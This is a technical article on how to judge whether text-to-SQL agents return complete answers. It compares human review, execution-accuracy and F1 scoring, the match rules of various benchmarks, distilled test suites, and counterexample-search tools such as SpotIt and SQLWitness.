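Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), who introduced the BIRD benchmark in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, report higher human scores of 90.27 with notes explaining the data and 70.36 without them. These scores combine correctness with query speed, so they are not directly comparable with the 64%. The 20-point drop without notes suggests that much of the difficulty lies in knowing what the data means. The reference queries used to calculate such scores also contain errors, as Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*.

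An expert who is wrong a third of the time is still useful for checking an agent's answer. If the expert's query is wrong and the agent's is right, the results will usually differ, and looking up the disputed rows will show who made the mistake. This takes time but doesn't hide an omission. Omissions go unnoticed when both make the same mistake, because no difference in the results prompts anyone to look.

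More than half of the wrong answers came from queries that ran without errors and returned plausible results. This was true of 34 of the 65 wrong answers from people using the tool and 26 of the 43 from people writing queries by hand. Ipeirotis and Zheng did not record the tool's first draft of each query, so their data can't show how many of its mistakes users caught.

### Choosing the right output on a tiny database

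Someone who can't read a query can still say what it ought to return, provided the database is small enough to take in at a glance. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, built a method called APEL on this idea. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes many candidate queries for one question. A program groups those that behave alike, keeps the 16 most common groups and gives each a starting probability based on how often it came up.
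2. The program searches for a database of at most 30 rows on which the likeliest candidates return different outputs.
3. A person reads the question and the small database, then picks the right output from up to six, or "none of the above".
4. The program raises the probability of the candidates that return the chosen output. It asks up to three such questions and stops early if one candidate passes 90%.

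If *s* is a candidate query, *i* the small database and *r* the person's choice, the update in the last step is Bayes' rule:

$$p(s \mid r) \propto p(s)\, p(r \mid s(i)).$$

Suppose the candidates for the March request are a query on `labelled_on`, with a starting probability of 60%, and one on `shipped_on`, with 40%. The program builds a database with two orders. Order 5107 was labelled in February and shipped in March, and order 5240 was labelled in March and shipped in April. The `labelled_on` query returns 5240 and the `shipped_on` query returns 5107. A person only needs to be able to read the dates to choose 5107.

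Zhong and colleagues began by assuming that a person knows the right output 70% of the time and otherwise guesses. With three options, including "none of the above", the chance of picking the right one is then 0.8 and the chance of picking a particular wrong one is 0.1. The probability of the `shipped_on` query rises to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.1} \approx 84\%,$$

and a second answer that favours it would bring this to about 98%. Zhong and colleagues later replaced the assumed 70% with error rates estimated for each person and each database.

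A person can work out the whole answer from two rows, or from eight, the average number in the study. They can then see a missing row as easily as a wrong one, so the method works well for finding omissions.

Eleven university students with no SQL experience tested it by labelling 240 questions from the Spider benchmark. They picked the right output 72% of the time. After the program combined their choices, 75% of the resulting queries were correct. The database experts who wrote Spider's original queries also scored 75%, and the language model's first choice, without human help, scored 59%. The students did better than the experts on hard questions (73% against 63%) and worse on easy ones (83% against 93%). They could not have scored above 88% overall, because none of the 16 candidate queries was right for the remaining questions.

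These scores depend on a corrected set of answers that two of the researchers made using APEL itself, changing 61 of the 240 original queries. Any fault that APEL can't reveal could have remained in the corrected set and gone uncounted. However, the two researchers kept the original query wherever the question was ambiguous, and Spider's corresponding author endorsed the changes.

Several of the faults they found in the experts' queries were omissions. A query for the youngest person returned only one when several shared the lowest age. Another was supposed to list every singer and how many concerts each had given, but left out singers who had given none. A third counted countries whose government was a "Republic" and missed those with a "Federal Republic".

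An evaluator could use the method on an agent by adding the agent's query to the candidates and checking whether the method rules it out. This would test only the query, and would miss the same problems that reading the query misses. The method also works less well when requests are vague. Some students lost time on a question about how many friends Kyle has, because the data might contain two Kyles.

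Later tools, such as ParSEval (2025), also build databases on which two queries return different results, but Zhang and colleagues list them as a way of comparing a query with a trusted reference. The finding that people who don't know SQL can match experts is still based on these eleven students.

### When two reviewers agree

Evaluators often report how far reviewers agree as a sign that their verdicts are reliable. The plain percentage can mislead. If two reviewers each pass 90% of replies at random, they will agree on 82% of them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

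$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. For these two reviewers, 90% observed agreement would give a kappa of only 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Even a high kappa shows only that the reviewers agree. They may both misread the request in the same way, or the material they review may not show the omission. If each reviewer misses seven of every eleven faulty queries, as in the results for whole queries, and they err independently, both will miss $(7/11)^2 \approx 40\%$ of them. The third reviewer never sees these queries, because the first two agree on them. Even a third reviewer who was always right would therefore raise the share caught to only 60%. In practice the share would probably be lower, since a fault that one reviewer finds hard to spot is usually hard for the next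 one too.

Reviewers are also more likely to agree with an earlier verdict when they can see it. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for long data analyses, used an AI agent to sort wrong answers by type of error and then had people check samples of 200. People who did not see the agent's label chose the same one 81.5% of the time (kappa 0.75). On another sample, people who were asked to verify the label agreed with it 89% of the time (kappa 0.87), even though that sample deliberately included borderline cases. Deference is a likely reason, but the samples differed, so there may be others. The risk of deference is a good reason to have the two reviewers work separately.

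### What each judgement costs

Researchers have recorded how long several kinds of checking took and how much they paid the participants. An experienced analyst who knows a company's data would cost more.

| Task | Minutes per item | Pay per item |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a whole query (Zhang and colleagues) | 9 | a small gift card per person |
| Reading a query in blocks (Zhang and colleagues) | 14 | a small gift card per person |
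| Writing a query by hand (Ipeirotis and Zheng) | 10 | $8.33 |
| Repairing a wrong query (Ning and colleagues) | 2 | $0.68 |
| Choosing outputs on small databases (Zhong and colleagues) | 2–4 | $0.50–0.83 |

An average of 2.5 students looked at each question in the small-database study, so each label cost about $1.25 to $2.10 in total. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether this is cheaper than paying experts.

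At nine minutes each, checking the queries behind 1,000 replies takes one expert about 150 hours. If two experts check every reply, it takes about 300 hours of their combined time. The checking has to be repeated for every new version of the agent, because a verdict applies only to the reply the reviewer saw. If the new version lists 38 orders where the old one listed 36, someone has to judge the new list. A reference query, by contrast, can be reused to check many replies to the same request.

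Long sessions also wear reviewers down. Some of the students using APEL found the work boring and didn't want to do it again, and a few questions required adding six-digit numbers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study in which people scored AI answers over several rounds, reports "overwhelming cognitive load" among evaluators and analysts, which it says may have affected the results.

In Ipeirotis and Zheng's study, users of the AI tool spent longer on the questions they got wrong (456 seconds on average) than on those they got right (374 seconds). This makes it less clear that people approve wrong answers because they hurry or trust the system too much. Ipeirotis and Zheng take it to mean that people mostly went wrong where they were stuck. If so, giving reviewers someone to ask about the data would help more than telling them to be more careful, but the people who can answer such questions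 are usually few and busy.

### What the reviewer gets to see

A reviewer may need to see more than the requester. The northern manager's permissions are enough for checking her 25 orders, but checking that the agent leaked none of the other 15 requires a person or program that can recognise them. If the records are medical or financial, a panel of three reviewers exposes them to three people instead of one.

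Reading the query exposes the least data, since the reviewer needs only the request, the table structure and the SQL. Zhang and colleagues cite the privacy of company data as one reason for checking queries without running them. But a reviewer who reads only the query can't see what the agent left out of its reply. An expert who writes an independent query can limit the exposure by having a program compare the results and looking only at the rows that differ.

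Even a small database can expose private data. APEL fills its databases with individual values copied from an existing one, sometimes slightly changed, because random values confused people. This did no harm with a public benchmark, but with a company's records, the students would see real customers' data unless an evaluator invented realistic names and figures.

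## How is an answer compared automatically with a correct result?

A program runs the reference query and the agent's query on the same copy of the database and checks whether the results match. The verdict depends on which differences the program ignores.

### Running both queries

The comparison has four steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the database.
2. Run the reference query and the agent's query on this copy, both with the requester's access rights.
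3. Normalise the values, so that "Hartmann" with a stray space equals "Hartmann" and the text "5107" equals the number 5107.
4. Compare the rows.

Without a frozen copy, the data could change between the two runs, and the results would differ even if both queries were right. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* describes this kind of problem in Spider2-Snow, a benchmark of 547 questions. The company's revised version has 23 fewer questions because the data behind some had changed and the databases for others were no longer available.

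For the March request, the last step can itself be a query. If the evaluator has saved the two results as tables, this one lists the orders that the agent's query missed:

```sql
SELECT order_id FROM reference_result
EXCEPT
SELECT order_id FROM agent_result;
```

It returns four orders. With the two tables swapped, it returns the two wrong orders. These lists are the most useful output of the comparison, but benchmarks usually reduce them to a pass or a fail.

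### Execution accuracy and F1

Execution accuracy is the share of requests that pass. For *N* requests, with $A_i$ as the agent's result for request *i* and $B_i$ as the reference result,

$$\text{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[A_i = B_i],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the results match and 0 otherwise.

The reply to the March request gets 0 because it has only 34 of the 40 orders, plus two wrong ones. An execution accuracy of 60% could therefore mean that the other 40% of answers were each missing just one row, or that they were useless.

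The F1 score, the harmonic mean of completeness and precision, gives credit for the 34 correct orders:

$$F_1 = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|} = \frac{2 \times 34}{36 + 40} \approx 0.89.$$

F1 doesn't show which kind of error the agent made. A reply with all 40 orders and ten wrong ones also scores 0.89, although it omits nothing. An evaluator who cares about omissions should report completeness and precision separately.

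### Rules that change the verdict

Whether two results "match" depends on several choices. In each of these examples, the same pair of results can pass or fail:

| Choice | Reference result | Agent's result | Passes if the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Osei, Osei, Barros | Osei, Barros | ignores duplicates |
| Row order | 5240, 5112, 5107 | 5107, 5112, 5240 | ignores order |
| Extra columns | 5107 | 5107, 2026-03-02 | allows extra columns |
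| Rounding | 33.33 | 33.3333 | rounds to two decimals |
| Ties in a top five | four names and Osei | the same four and Barros | accepts either tied name |
| Empty results | no rows | no rows | counts two empty results as a match |

The rule on duplicates can hide an omission. If the request was for the customer on each order, Osei should appear twice, and an agent that lists the name once has dropped a row. If the request was for the customers who received something, listing the name once is enough. The right rule therefore depends on the request. This is also true for row order, which matters if the requester asked for the newest orders first but usually doesn't otherwise.

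An extra column doesn't make an answer less complete, so a comparison that fails an answer for having one is testing something other than completeness. Rounding values before comparing them allows for small differences but not for a different scale. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for agents that prepare data for analysis, describes a column for the growth rate of each country's economy. The agent gave 0.0441 for Aruba, and the stored answer was 4.41. All 178 of the agent's values were exactly one hundredth of the stored ones, so the formula was right and only the percentage format differed. Rounding can also make different values count as equal, since 0.001 and 0.004 both become 0.00 at two decimal places.

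When there is a tie, a request can have more than one complete answer. Suppose six customers placed 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 5 orders. A request for the top five customers could be answered with either of two equally good lists of five names, or with all six names. If the evaluator stores only one of these answers, it can mark other correct answers wrong. A simple remedy is to store several acceptable results. Spider2-Snow had 1,544 stored result files for its 547 questions when Emergence AI examined it.

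Empty results need their own rule because completeness becomes 0/0 when the correct result has no rows. If nothing shipped on Sunday 1 March, an agent that returns no orders is right, but an agent that misspelt a value in its query would also return none. Emergence AI patched the benchmark's scoring script to treat empty results consistently. A query that crashes should fail, even though it also returns no rows.

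### What the main benchmarks count as a match

BIRD's scoring script compares the two results as sets of rows, so it ignores duplicates and row order but fails an answer with an extra column. Spider 2.0 is a harder successor to Spider, with databases closer to those of real companies. Its script checks that the agent's result contains each required column, ignores extra columns and accepts small numerical differences.

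Spider 2.0 also has settings for individual questions that control whether row order matters and which columns the script checks. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc*, an extension for queries that call AI functions, uses the same settings. For its question about the day on which COVID-19 cases grew fastest, the script checks only the first column. LiveSQLBench attaches test cases to each task, so the rules can vary from task to task.

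If a request asks only for order numbers, a reply that also includes shipping dates would fail on BIRD but pass on Spider 2.0. A reply that drops a duplicate row would pass on BIRD but fail on Spider 2.0. These differences are one reason not to compare scores across benchmarks.

The comparison rules can affect how many answers count as correct. In *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026) tested two versions of an agent on a database of 8.6 million Chicago crime records. They ran each version five times on every combination of 96 questions and four prompts, which produced 3,840 responses. Their comparison program ignored row order, column names and letter case, and rounded numbers to two decimals. It counted duplicates and rejected extra columns. By these rules, 73.5% of the responses matched the reference.

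A language model then reviewed the 676 results that had run but didn't match the reference, and accepted 459 as equivalent, which raised the score to 85.5%. The model's stated reasons included an extra column, or weekday names where the reference had numbers. Many of these decisions were probably right, but nobody checked them.

The choice of rule also changed which prompt scored higher. When Rao and colleagues added four worked examples to a prompt that already contained detailed instructions, the simpler agent's exact matches rose from 77.3% to 83.5%. With the judge's decisions included, its score fell from 93.1% to 91.5%. The examples were reference queries from the same benchmark, but for questions that weren't scored. Rao and colleagues think the examples steered the model towards the reference's choice of columns and format without making it right more often, which fits both figures.

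The judge could miss omitted rows because it received at most the first 20 rows and 700 characters of each result, without the total number of rows. If an agent had returned the first 36 rows of a 40-row reference result, the program would have detected the difference, but the judge could then have overruled the program without having received the missing rows. The longest reference result had 77 rows, so this could have happened on some questions. An evaluator can avoid this by letting a judge decide on formats and columns but never on missing rows.

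### Partial credit

In June 2024, BIRD added a score called soft F1 to Mini-Dev, a set of 500 questions for testing systems during development. It gives credit for individual cells. The script removes duplicate rows and pairs the remaining rows by position, the agent's first with the reference's first and so on. For each pair, it works out which cells appear in both rows, regardless of column order. Let *m* be the total share of cells that match, *a* the share found only in the agent's rows and *r* the share found only in the reference's rows, each added up over all the rows. Then

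$$\text{soft } F_1 = \frac{2m}{2m + a + r}.$$

Suppose the reference has the rows (5107, Hartmann) and (5112, Osei), and the agent returns (Hartmann, 5107) and (5112, Barros). The first pair of rows matches fully despite the swapped columns. In the second pair only 5112 matches, which counts as half a match. So *m* = 1.5, *a* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.5, and the score is 0.75, while execution accuracy would be 0.

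Pairing rows by position makes the score unreliable when rows are missing, because it depends on which ones. If the reference lists orders 5107, 5112 and 5120 in that order, an answer that omits the last one scores 0.8. An answer that omits the first scores 0, because 5112 is paired with 5107 and 5120 with 5112, so nothing matches. Both answers are two thirds complete. When the rows have an identifier such as `order_id`, matching them by that and calculating completeness directly is better.

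*Redefining text to SQL metrics* proposes another kind of partial credit, which combines the similarity of the two result tables, scored by fixed rules, with the similarity of the two queries in meaning and structure. Query similarity seems a poor guide to completeness. The query on `labelled_on` differs from the correct one only in a column name, so the two would probably be rated very similar, yet it misses four orders.

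### When the answer is a single number

None of these scores can measure completeness when the request is for a total or an average. The query reads many rows but returns one, so the result has no missing rows to count.

Suppose an agent is asked for the average value of four orders worth €100, €200, €300 and €400. The correct answer is €250. If the agent's query leaves out the first and last orders, the average is still €250, so comparing the results can't reveal that half of the orders are missing, and the answer passes.

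A total is more likely to be wrong, but it doesn't show how much is missing. If the agent reports €600 instead of €1,000, its query may have missed one order of €400 or two orders of €100 and €300. If the table records refunds as negative amounts, missing some refunds makes the total too high. Even a count can mislead. The March query's count of 38 looks like 95% completeness, but the query found only 90% of the orders.

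To measure completeness when the answer is a calculated number, an evaluator has to compare the rows each query used to calculate it. For a simple total, this means replacing the sum with `order_id` in both queries and running them again. It takes more work when a query calculates averages of averages or filters by a total, because someone has to decide which rows count as its input.

Counts should match the correct result exactly. Allowing a difference of 1% is sensible for a rounded average, but with a count of 4,000 orders, an agent could miss 40 of them and still pass.

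### Scoring the written reply

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents the Data Agent Benchmark, built to score replies directly. The first version, from March 2026, had 54 questions on 12 datasets across four database systems. The current version has 104 questions on 17 datasets.

The researchers first interviewed six companies building such agents about what made real requests difficult. Company data is private, so they took public data and made it messier. In a set of book reviews, for example, the same book became `bid_123` in one table and `bref_123` in another. They moved publication dates from their own column into sentences, then split the tables between two database systems. Preparing each dataset took about 50 hours.

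The correct answers come from the data as it was before these changes, which makes completeness easier to judge. If an agent fails to connect `bid_123` with `bref_123` and loses a book, the evaluator can detect the omission without writing a perfect query for the messy version. Two of the researchers also solved every question independently. When they disagreed, the cause was almost always ambiguous wording, which they then fixed.

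Each question has its own script, which searches the text of the reply:

- For a number, the reply must contain a value within a set tolerance.
- For a single name or title, the reply must contain that text. Where several spellings are valid, the script accepts small differences.
- For a list, every item must appear.
- For pairs, such as books and their ratings, every book must appear with its rating nearby.

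A reply passes if it contains the complete correct answer, even if it also contains wrong information. For the March request, a reply with 39 of the 40 orders would fail, while one that listed all 4,000 orders in the table would pass. Ma and colleagues accept this because finding wrong extras would need a person or an LLM judge, and scoring would no longer be quick and repeatable. A pass on a list question is therefore good evidence of completeness but not of precision.

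The main score is the average success rate per attempt, with every dataset counting equally:

| System | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, best in the first version | 54 | 38% |
| Reference agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | 54 | 55.5% |
| Permute's agent with Claude Opus 5, basic version | 54 | 84.1% |
| Permute's agent with Claude Opus 5, full version | 54 | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.5, best in the current version | 104 | 57% |

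The two Permute results come from *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026), by Torres and Mills, who work for the company. Their full version uses a separate trained model to infer what each column and table means before the agent starts. It succeeded in 258 of 270 attempts and ranked first of 40 entries when they submitted it. They write that the results were externally validated, but they haven't released the code. EPIC Data Lab, the Berkeley group behind the benchmark, has entrants run their own agents and send in the answers, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

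Even so, the 54 questions no longer seem to leave much room for improvement. The basic version, without the extra model, already reached 84.1%. The 94.7% score is not comparable with GPT-5.5's 57%, because the current version of the benchmark has different questions and Ma and colleagues tested it with earlier models than Opus 5.

Some failures come from records left out of a calculation. None of the three agents tested on the current version solved any of the questions about patents, which depend on dates written in forms such as "March the 18th, 2019". The agents searched for dates with fixed text patterns, and no pattern covered every form. Any patent whose date didn't match was left out of the yearly figures. The final answer is a list of technical fields, so a reader can't tell how many patents are missing. Torres and Mills must have solved some of these questions, because each of the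 12 datasets is worth 8.3 points and they lost only 5.3.

One question on share prices is better designed for finding omissions. It asks for a list of all the funds that traded above $200 in 2015 and how many there were. If the count is too low, an evaluator can check the list to see which funds are missing.

### A faithful summary of an incomplete result

Rao and colleagues scored the written replies in the Chicago study differently. Their judge gave each reply 1 to 5 points for how well it reflected the rows the agent's own query had returned, without comparing it with the reference. A reply earned 5 points if its names and numbers were correct and it left out nothing important.

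By this standard, the wholesaler's agent could have earned full marks by listing all 38 orders that its query returned, even though the query missed four orders and included two that did not belong. The score helps detect errors introduced between the query result and the reply, but it doesn't measure whether the answer as a whole is correct.

Execution accuracy has the opposite gap, because it checks the query but not the reply. In the Chicago study, the part of the agent that wrote the reply received only the first ten rows of the result. If such an agent wrote a perfect query for the March request, it would score 1 on execution accuracy, but its reply could name at most ten of the 40 orders.

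The agents also made mistakes when copying numbers. One query returned 2,158,897 arrests, but the reply gave 2,158,806. Rao and colleagues checked 849 replies to questions whose result was a single whole number of at least 1,000, and only 47% repeated that number exactly. With the three more detailed prompts, the simpler agent's queries were right about 92% of the time by the judge-assisted score, but only 21% of its replies to these questions gave the right number.

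The errors stopped partway through the experiment. From then on, all 289 replies of this kind were exact, although the researchers hadn't changed the code. They suspect that the company hosting the model changed something, but they couldn't confirm it. The 47% is therefore not a typical error rate, but the episode shows that queries can score very well while most of the numbers in the replies are wrong.

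Rao and colleagues suggest having a program check that every number in a reply also appears in the query's result. This would have caught the wrong number of arrests, but not the two orders that the wholesaler's agent left out, because it checks only what the reply contains. For a list, the program also has to check that each row of the result appears in the reply.

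## Does a matching result show that the query is right?

A matching result shows only that two queries agree on the database the evaluator used. Suppose the wholesaler's test copy held a single order, 5112, which the warehouse labelled and shipped on 3 March. The faulty query on `labelled_on` and the correct one on `shipped_on` would both return it, and the agent would pass. Adding order 5107, which was labelled in February and shipped in March, would make the two queries return different results.

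If a wrong query returns the right result, how much that matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A reply that lists all 40 March orders is complete however the agent found them. But evaluators usually test an agent to predict how it will do on other data, and a result that matched by luck is weak evidence of that.

### Completeness on every database

Query A is contained in query B if, on every possible database, B returns every row that A returns. Two queries are equivalent if each is contained in the other, which means their results match on every database. Let *R* be the reference query, *G* the agent's query, and $R(D)$ and $G(D)$ their results on database *D*.

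- The agent's query is complete on every database if $R(D) \subseteq G(D)$ for all *D*.
- It never returns a wrong row if $G(D) \subseteq R(D)$ for all *D*.
- The two queries are equivalent if both conditions hold.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two different queries that return the same result. One selects every `id` greater than 1, and the other selects every `id` greater than 2. On a table with the ids 1, 3 and 7, both return 3 and 7. If the ids are whole numbers, the results differ only when the table has a row with id 2.

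If the reference is "greater than 2", an agent that writes "greater than 1" will always give a complete answer, though it may return one extra row. If the reference is "greater than 1", an agent that writes "greater than 2" will never return a wrong row but will miss id 2. For the March request, neither query is guaranteed to return every row the other does, so the query on `labelled_on` can both miss orders and add wrong ones.

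An evaluator who cares only about omissions could therefore check only that the agent's result includes every expected row. This works for lists, but for a count or an average, the evaluator has to check the rows used to calculate it.

### When a program can decide

A program can always decide containment for queries that only join tables, test whether values are equal and pick columns. Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin proved this in 1977 with a method that needs just one carefully chosen database.

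Suppose the wholesaler keeps each customer's region in a separate table. The reference lists orders from customers in the North, and the agent's query lists orders from any customer on file. The program builds the smallest database on which the reference returns a row. It contains one order, one customer and the region "North". The agent's query returns this order too. By Chandra and Merlin's theorem, this means that on any database the agent's query returns every row that the reference returns, so its answer is always complete.

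The program tests the other direction by building the smallest database for the agent's query. The customer's region can now be anything, so the program fills in a placeholder. The reference query doesn't return the order in this database, which shows that the agent's query can return orders that don't belong.

Yehoshua Sagiv and Mihalis Yannakakis extended the result in 1980 to queries that combine alternatives, as `OR` does. Anthony Klug extended it in 1988 to queries with comparisons such as "greater than", for which the program has to try every possible order of the values. The March request needs such a comparison, so a program could determine whether an agent's simple query for it is equivalent to the reference. All three results apply only when duplicate rows are ignored.

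The guarantee disappears once queries can subtract one set of rows from another, as in a request for customers who received nothing in March. In 1950, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether some finite structure makes it true. A query with subtraction can express any such statement by returning a row exactly when the statement holds. A program that could always determine whether that query is equivalent to one that never returns anything would therefore solve the problem Trakhtenbrot proved unsolvable.

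Equivalence is undecidable for SQL as a whole, although programs can prove it for many pairs of queries. According to Klopfenstein and colleagues, the programs that give full proofs typically support only a limited part of SQL and can't produce an example when two queries differ. An evaluator can also look for a counterexample, which is a database on which the two queries return different results. Finding one proves that the queries are not equivalent, but they may still not be equivalent even if their results match on a thousand databases.

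### Many test databases instead of one

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, replaced the single test database with a test suite, a small set of databases chosen to expose likely mistakes. They built suites for the Spider benchmark in three steps:

1. A program makes near-miss variants of the reference query by changing one thing at a time. It may raise a number by one, swap "greater than" for "at least", use another column or drop a condition. Each reference had 94 variants on average.
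2. The program generates 1,000 random databases for each set of tables. It mixes in values from the reference and close neighbours, so a condition on people aged 34 or over produces some who are 33, 34 and 35.
3. It keeps a database only if it exposes a variant that none of the databases kept so far has exposed. This left an average of 42 databases per reference.

The evaluator then runs the agent's query and the reference on every database in the suite, and the agent fails if any pair of results differs. For the March request, one variant would test `labelled_on` instead of `shipped_on`. To expose it, the suite would need an order like 5107 or 5240, which has only one of its two dates in March.

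Building the suites took about a week on 16 processors. Running all the reference queries on them took 75 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on Spider's original databases.

Zhong, Yu and Klein used the suites to recheck 21 systems from the Spider leaderboard of the time. On average, 6.5% of a system's queries matched the reference on the original database but failed on the suite, and the highest rate for any system was 9.0%. On the hardest questions, the average was 11.0% and the maximum 17.6%. The systems' overall ranking barely changed.

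These rates are out of date because the systems predate today's large language models. The rise with difficulty is more likely to have lasted, since a longer query has more parts that a single database may fail to test.

The researchers also checked 100 queries that the suite accepted but Spider's official score, which compared the text of the queries, rejected. All 100 were equivalent to the reference. But random data rarely exposes some differences. A query for dogs younger than average and one for dogs no older than average return different results only if some dog is exactly the average age.

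A test suite can also overlook conditions that only the agent's query contains. Suppose the agent adds a condition that excludes the customer Lindqvist. This loses rows only on a database where Lindqvist has an order, and the suite may not have such a database, because the program took its values from the reference. Zhong, Yu and Klein acknowledge that a suite may not cover every part of the agent's query. They never saw a model write a query that differed from the reference only in extreme cases, but they advised others to check again later. This lack of coverage is a serious gap when judging completeness, because unneeded conditions are an obvious way to lose rows.

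### Searching for a counterexample

SpotIt, the tool that Klopfenstein and colleagues built, looks for a counterexample to each particular pair of queries. It works in five steps:

1. It sets up each table as a few rows of unknown values. A date, for example, becomes an unknown year, month and day, with rules for the length of each month and for leap years.
2. It translates both queries into constraints on these unknowns. It adds the database's own rules, such as unique order numbers, and the requirement that the two results differ.
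3. It passes everything to an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. The search starts with one row per table and goes up to five. Any solution is a database on which the queries differ.
4. It runs both queries on that database in SQLite, a widely used database program, and discards the counterexample if the results match after all.
5. It tries each confirmed counterexample on the other systems' queries for the same question.

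For "greater than 1" against "greater than 2", with one row whose id is *x*, the requirement that the results differ becomes

$$(x > 1 \land x \le 2) \lor (x > 2 \land x \le 1).$$

The first half describes a row that only "greater than 1" returns, and 2 is the only whole number that satisfies it. The second half describes a row that only "greater than 2" returns, and no number satisfies it. An evaluator could test containment in one direction by using just one half. SpotIt's published scores use both, so they don't separate missing rows from wrongly added ones.

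Klopfenstein and colleagues obtained the queries that ten systems had written for 1,533 BIRD questions. They applied SpotIt only to queries that had already passed BIRD's own test, which compares results on one database. These are the scores of five of the ten systems, before any reuse of counterexamples:

| System | BIRD's test | SpotIt | Rank on BIRD's test | Rank with SpotIt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
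| CSC-32B | 71.3% | 58.8% | 1 | 3 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% | 59.8% | 2 | 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% | 55.9% | 3 | 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% | 59.5% | 4 | 2 |
| SLM-SQL | 63.4% | 51.4% | 10 | 10 |

Scores fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points across all ten systems. For CSC-32B, this means about 190 of the 1,094 queries that had passed, or more than one in six, were not equivalent to the reference. Reusing the counterexamples lowered the scores by up to one more point and put CSC-32B in fourth place.

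For every system, the search found a counterexample in less than four seconds on average. Small databases were usually enough. Allowing two rows per table instead of one exposed many more differences, but going beyond three added little. Between 93% and 96% of the counterexamples were still counterexamples when run in SQLite.

### What the search misses

If SpotIt can't translate a query, or runs out of time, the query keeps its pass. On BIRD this affects few queries, because SpotIt could translate about 94% to 97% of the pairs. Klopfenstein and colleagues also tried it on 135 questions from the harder Spider 2.0, where coverage was much lower:

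| System | Passed the benchmark's test | SpotIt could translate | Found to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSQL | 46 | 28 (61%) | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 29 (51%) | 8 |

More than half of the OmniSQL queries that SpotIt could check differed from the reference, as did more than a quarter of GPT-5's. The samples are small, and the queries that SpotIt could translate are probably the simpler ones. Still, GPT-5's score on these questions fell from 42.2% to 36.3%, and it would probably have fallen further if SpotIt had been able to check the other 28. About half of the queries that SpotIt couldn't translate used window functions, which calculate things like ranks and running totals.

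Coverage also depends on the database software. In *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation*, An and Rigger (2026) ran several of these tools on 26,665 pairs of queries. SpotIt and the two other solver-based tools they tested each failed to process at least 44% of the pairs written for PostgreSQL and at least 95% of those for Microsoft's SQL Server.

A solver can also wrongly report that two queries are equivalent. An and Rigger found that VeriEQL, the checker SpotIt builds on, treated the condition `name = 'a'` as equivalent to `name = 'a' OR name2 = 'b'`. If the reference query used the second condition and an agent's query used the first, the agent would miss every row that matches only on `name2`, and VeriEQL would still pass its query. *VeriPIE* (2026), which uses similar checks to choose between candidate queries, accordingly treats a search that finds no counterexample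 as evidence only within the solver's model of SQL and the size limit.

An and Rigger's own tool, SQLWitness, runs both queries in the real database software instead of modelling SQL. It generates tiny random test databases from the constants in both queries, plus neighbouring values for numbers. An extra condition on Lindqvist would thus put Lindqvist into the test data. The tool processed every pair, took 0.12 seconds on average and found more counterexamples than the competing tools on all six benchmarks.

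SQLWitness missed 7% to 9% of the non-equivalent query pairs that the two best rivals found on Spider and BIRD. For example, it can't distinguish sorting by longitude from sorting by the longitude's absolute value, because its starting values include no negative numbers. An evaluator could run SQLWitness first and give the pairs it can't distinguish to a solver.

### When two queries differ, which one is wrong?

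A counterexample shows that the agent's query and the reference differ, but not which is right. One BIRD question asks how many male patients who were tested between 1995 and 1997, and then diagnosed with Behcet disease, did not stay in the hospital. Both the reference and a system's query join the patient and examination tables and apply the same conditions, but the reference counts rows, while the system's query counts distinct patients.

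On BIRD's database, both return 2. They differ as soon as one patient has two matching examinations, for example:

| patient | sex | examined on | diagnosis | admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | male | 1996-03-04 | Behcet | no |
| 1 | male | 1996-09-10 | Behcet | no |

The reference returns 2 and the system's query returns 1. Both read the same two examinations, so neither has missed a row. Klopfenstein and colleagues call the question ambiguous, because someone interested in the hospital's workload might want the number of examinations. But the question is about patients, so the system's query seems the better reading. Someone who knows no SQL could make this judgement from the two rows, much as the students in the APEL study did with their small databases.

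Klopfenstein and colleagues examined the counterexamples for a random sample of 50 of CSC-32B's queries to see how often the query or the reference was at fault. The system's query was the main problem in 26% of them, and an ambiguous question was in 10%. The reference was faulty in the other 64%.

Some of the faults are hard to spot. One question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, where the values `-` and `+-` count as normal. The reference query has the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite treats `'+-'` as a separate condition that is always false, so the query excludes only `-` and includes patients with `+-`. All ten systems wrote queries that differ from this reference. The youngest patient in BIRD's database is the same either way, so the result matched.

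Other reference queries have plainer faults. One question asks about the first paying customer at a petrol station on a certain day, but its reference query sorts by the latest time instead of the earliest. Another asks for transactions after 1 January 2012, but its reference query includes that day.

If the sample of 50 is representative, only about three of the 12.5 points that CSC-32B lost come from its own mistakes, though with so small a sample the true figure could be anywhere from two to five. About eight more come from faulty reference queries. In many of these cases, CSC-32B probably deserved the pass BIRD's test gave it, even though the test compared its query with a wrong one. SpotIt's lower score therefore measures agreement with the reference more accurately than it measures how often the system is right.

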